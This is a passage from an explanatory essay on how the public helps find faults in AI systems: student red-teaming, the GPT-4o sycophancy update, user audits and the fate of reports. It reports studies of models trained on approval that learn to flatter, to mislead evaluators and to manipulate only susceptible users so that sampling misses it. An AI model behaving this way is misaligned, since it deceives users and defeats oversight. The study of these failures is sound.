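| Messages whose results the student rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The suggestions probably did help. Students tried more kinds of attack, and several said they had been short of ideas. But the students themselves decided what counted as a failure, and the helper flagged 275 of the 310 messages to them as failures. The students chose the same category as the helper for 264 of those, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

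Students also rated far more results as serious than they counted as failures, so a developer who sorted the reports by severity would start with many cases that the students themselves hadn't counted as failures. Park and colleagues suggest that experts who don't know which reports had AI help should judge the conversations. Until someone does that, the rise from 4% to 16% could reflect better attacks, a lower standard for failure, or both.

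Of the 71 students, 35 found nothing, with or without help. Twelve minutes is short, but it is probably longer than most people would volunteer.

### Thumbs up for a flatterer

The easiest way to involve the public in checking AI systems is to put two feedback buttons under every answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

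OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. It says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, but it hasn't published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

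Before releasing the model, OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched it, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process did not include a test for flattery at the time.

Users also helped to expose the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report, recounts their public complaints that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI says that early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown by the Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day.

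One likely reason people both rewarded the flattery and objected to it is that they use the button to rate whether they liked an answer, usually right after reading it. Someone may think praise for their own business plan is deserved, but find the same praise absurd in a screenshot of somebody else's terrible plan, or when they receive it for the tenth time in a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, also says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

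More ratings wouldn't have solved this. An approval rate near 50% has a typical random error of about five percentage points with 100 ratings, which shrinks to 0.05 points with a million. But if flattery raises approval by ten points, the company's measurement will still include those ten points after a million ratings.

### What a model learns from approval

The same process can teach a model to make errors that are hard to catch. Suppose people approve 90% of right answers, 10% of obviously wrong ones and 80% of convincingly wrong ones. A simple model of training is that each kind of answer becomes more or less common according to its approval rate:

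new share = old share × (approval rate / average approval rate)

If a chatbot starts with 50 right answers in every 100, 40 obvious errors and 10 convincing ones, two rounds of training give these figures, rounded to whole numbers:

| Per 100 answers | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 79 | 86 |
| Obviously wrong | 40 | 7 | 1 |
| Convincingly wrong | 10 | 14 | 14 |
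| Wrong and approved | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Share of wrong answers that people approve | 24% | 57% | 76% |

The later version of the chatbot is much better, but the number of errors that get past people has hardly changed, because training mostly removed errors they were already catching. People also have less reason to be suspicious, since they now see far fewer obvious mistakes.

Flattery is worse, because people may prefer it to the truth. Suppose users who hold a false belief approve 90% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that correct them. A chatbot that agrees with them 20% of the time at first will agree 56% of the time after four rounds of training on their approval. Real training is more complicated and also uses other scores, which is why weakening those scores mattered so much in OpenAI's case.

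Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. Over 150 hours of participants' time, they compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models more convincing but no better at answering questions about a text or at programming. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the questions and by 18% on the programming tasks.

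Wen and colleagues used ordinary scores and did not design the training to produce deception, whereas earlier experiments had often used scores that researchers deliberately made easy to exploit. The models are old and the results cover only two kinds of task, so the sizes of the increases may not apply to current systems, but the underlying problem remains wherever a company rewards a model for answers that people can't check properly.

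Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, the case closest to thumbs-up buttons. The models learned to manipulate users who responded well to it, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else. If the same happened with real users, the few who could report the manipulation would be pleased with the answers, and a random sample of conversations would rarely include them.

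Companies can still learn from thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says usually mean that something went wrong. A company could have staff read those conversations and identify the fault, without training the model directly on the ratings. This wouldn't help find errors in answers that people liked.

### Faults people recognise from their own lives

The public's best finds mostly rely on knowledge people have without studying AI. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collected 15 cases in which ordinary users exposed or investigated harmful behaviour in software, including image search, translation and credit scoring. In 2020, for example, Twitter users posted pictures suggesting that the site's automatic cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter tested the tool, found some bias and largely stopped using it.

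According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), experts can miss such faults because they lack the cultural knowledge to recognise the harm, or because the faults appear only when people use the system in ways the experts didn't expect.

People are also good at noticing that something is odd, but they may need help to find out what it means. In 2019, some married couples discovered that Apple's credit card gave the husband a much higher limit than the wife. They couldn't have established the cause from two credit limits. New York's financial regulator examined the lender's data and found no unlawful discrimination.

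Lay people have trouble noticing false statements outside their own knowledge, rare failures that don't happen to them, and answers that are wrong in a way they enjoy. These include some of the most serious errors, such as a wrong dose or a hidden weakness in a program. A better interface can help by supplying a comparison that users can't easily make themselves, as IndieLabel does by finding patterns in thousands of comments. It helps less when the user has no opinion to compare.

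### What happened to the reports

Some public complaints have had large effects, as with the GPT-4o update. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that investigations by users have led major technology companies to change or stop using algorithms, and lawmakers to propose new policies. But these are the well-known successes, and there is no list of the complaints that companies ignored.

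Reports from organised testing often lead to no visible change. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the field, found that developers' public responses to research on their models' weaknesses had been muted and that most of the weaknesses had persisted. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT and its terms of use, but only after the researchers published their findings, which they did 90 days after first telling the company. Those researchers were specialists with a finished paper, so a member of the public who sends in a screenshot would probably get less of a response.

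The 2024 DEF CON event did better because the developers attended and had agreed beforehand to change the documentation if the evidence was good enough. But documentation that rules out legal advice doesn't stop the model from giving it. The developers also received examples of attacks they could use to improve the next version of the model and its filter.

Park and colleagues interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems about what they would need in reports from the public. One wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, under the same conditions, to see whether it still worked. That requires the full conversation and the version of the model, which an interface can save automatically. A complaint that the chatbot "gave my mother dangerous advice" may be true and important, but without those details the developers can't tell whether they have fixed the fault.
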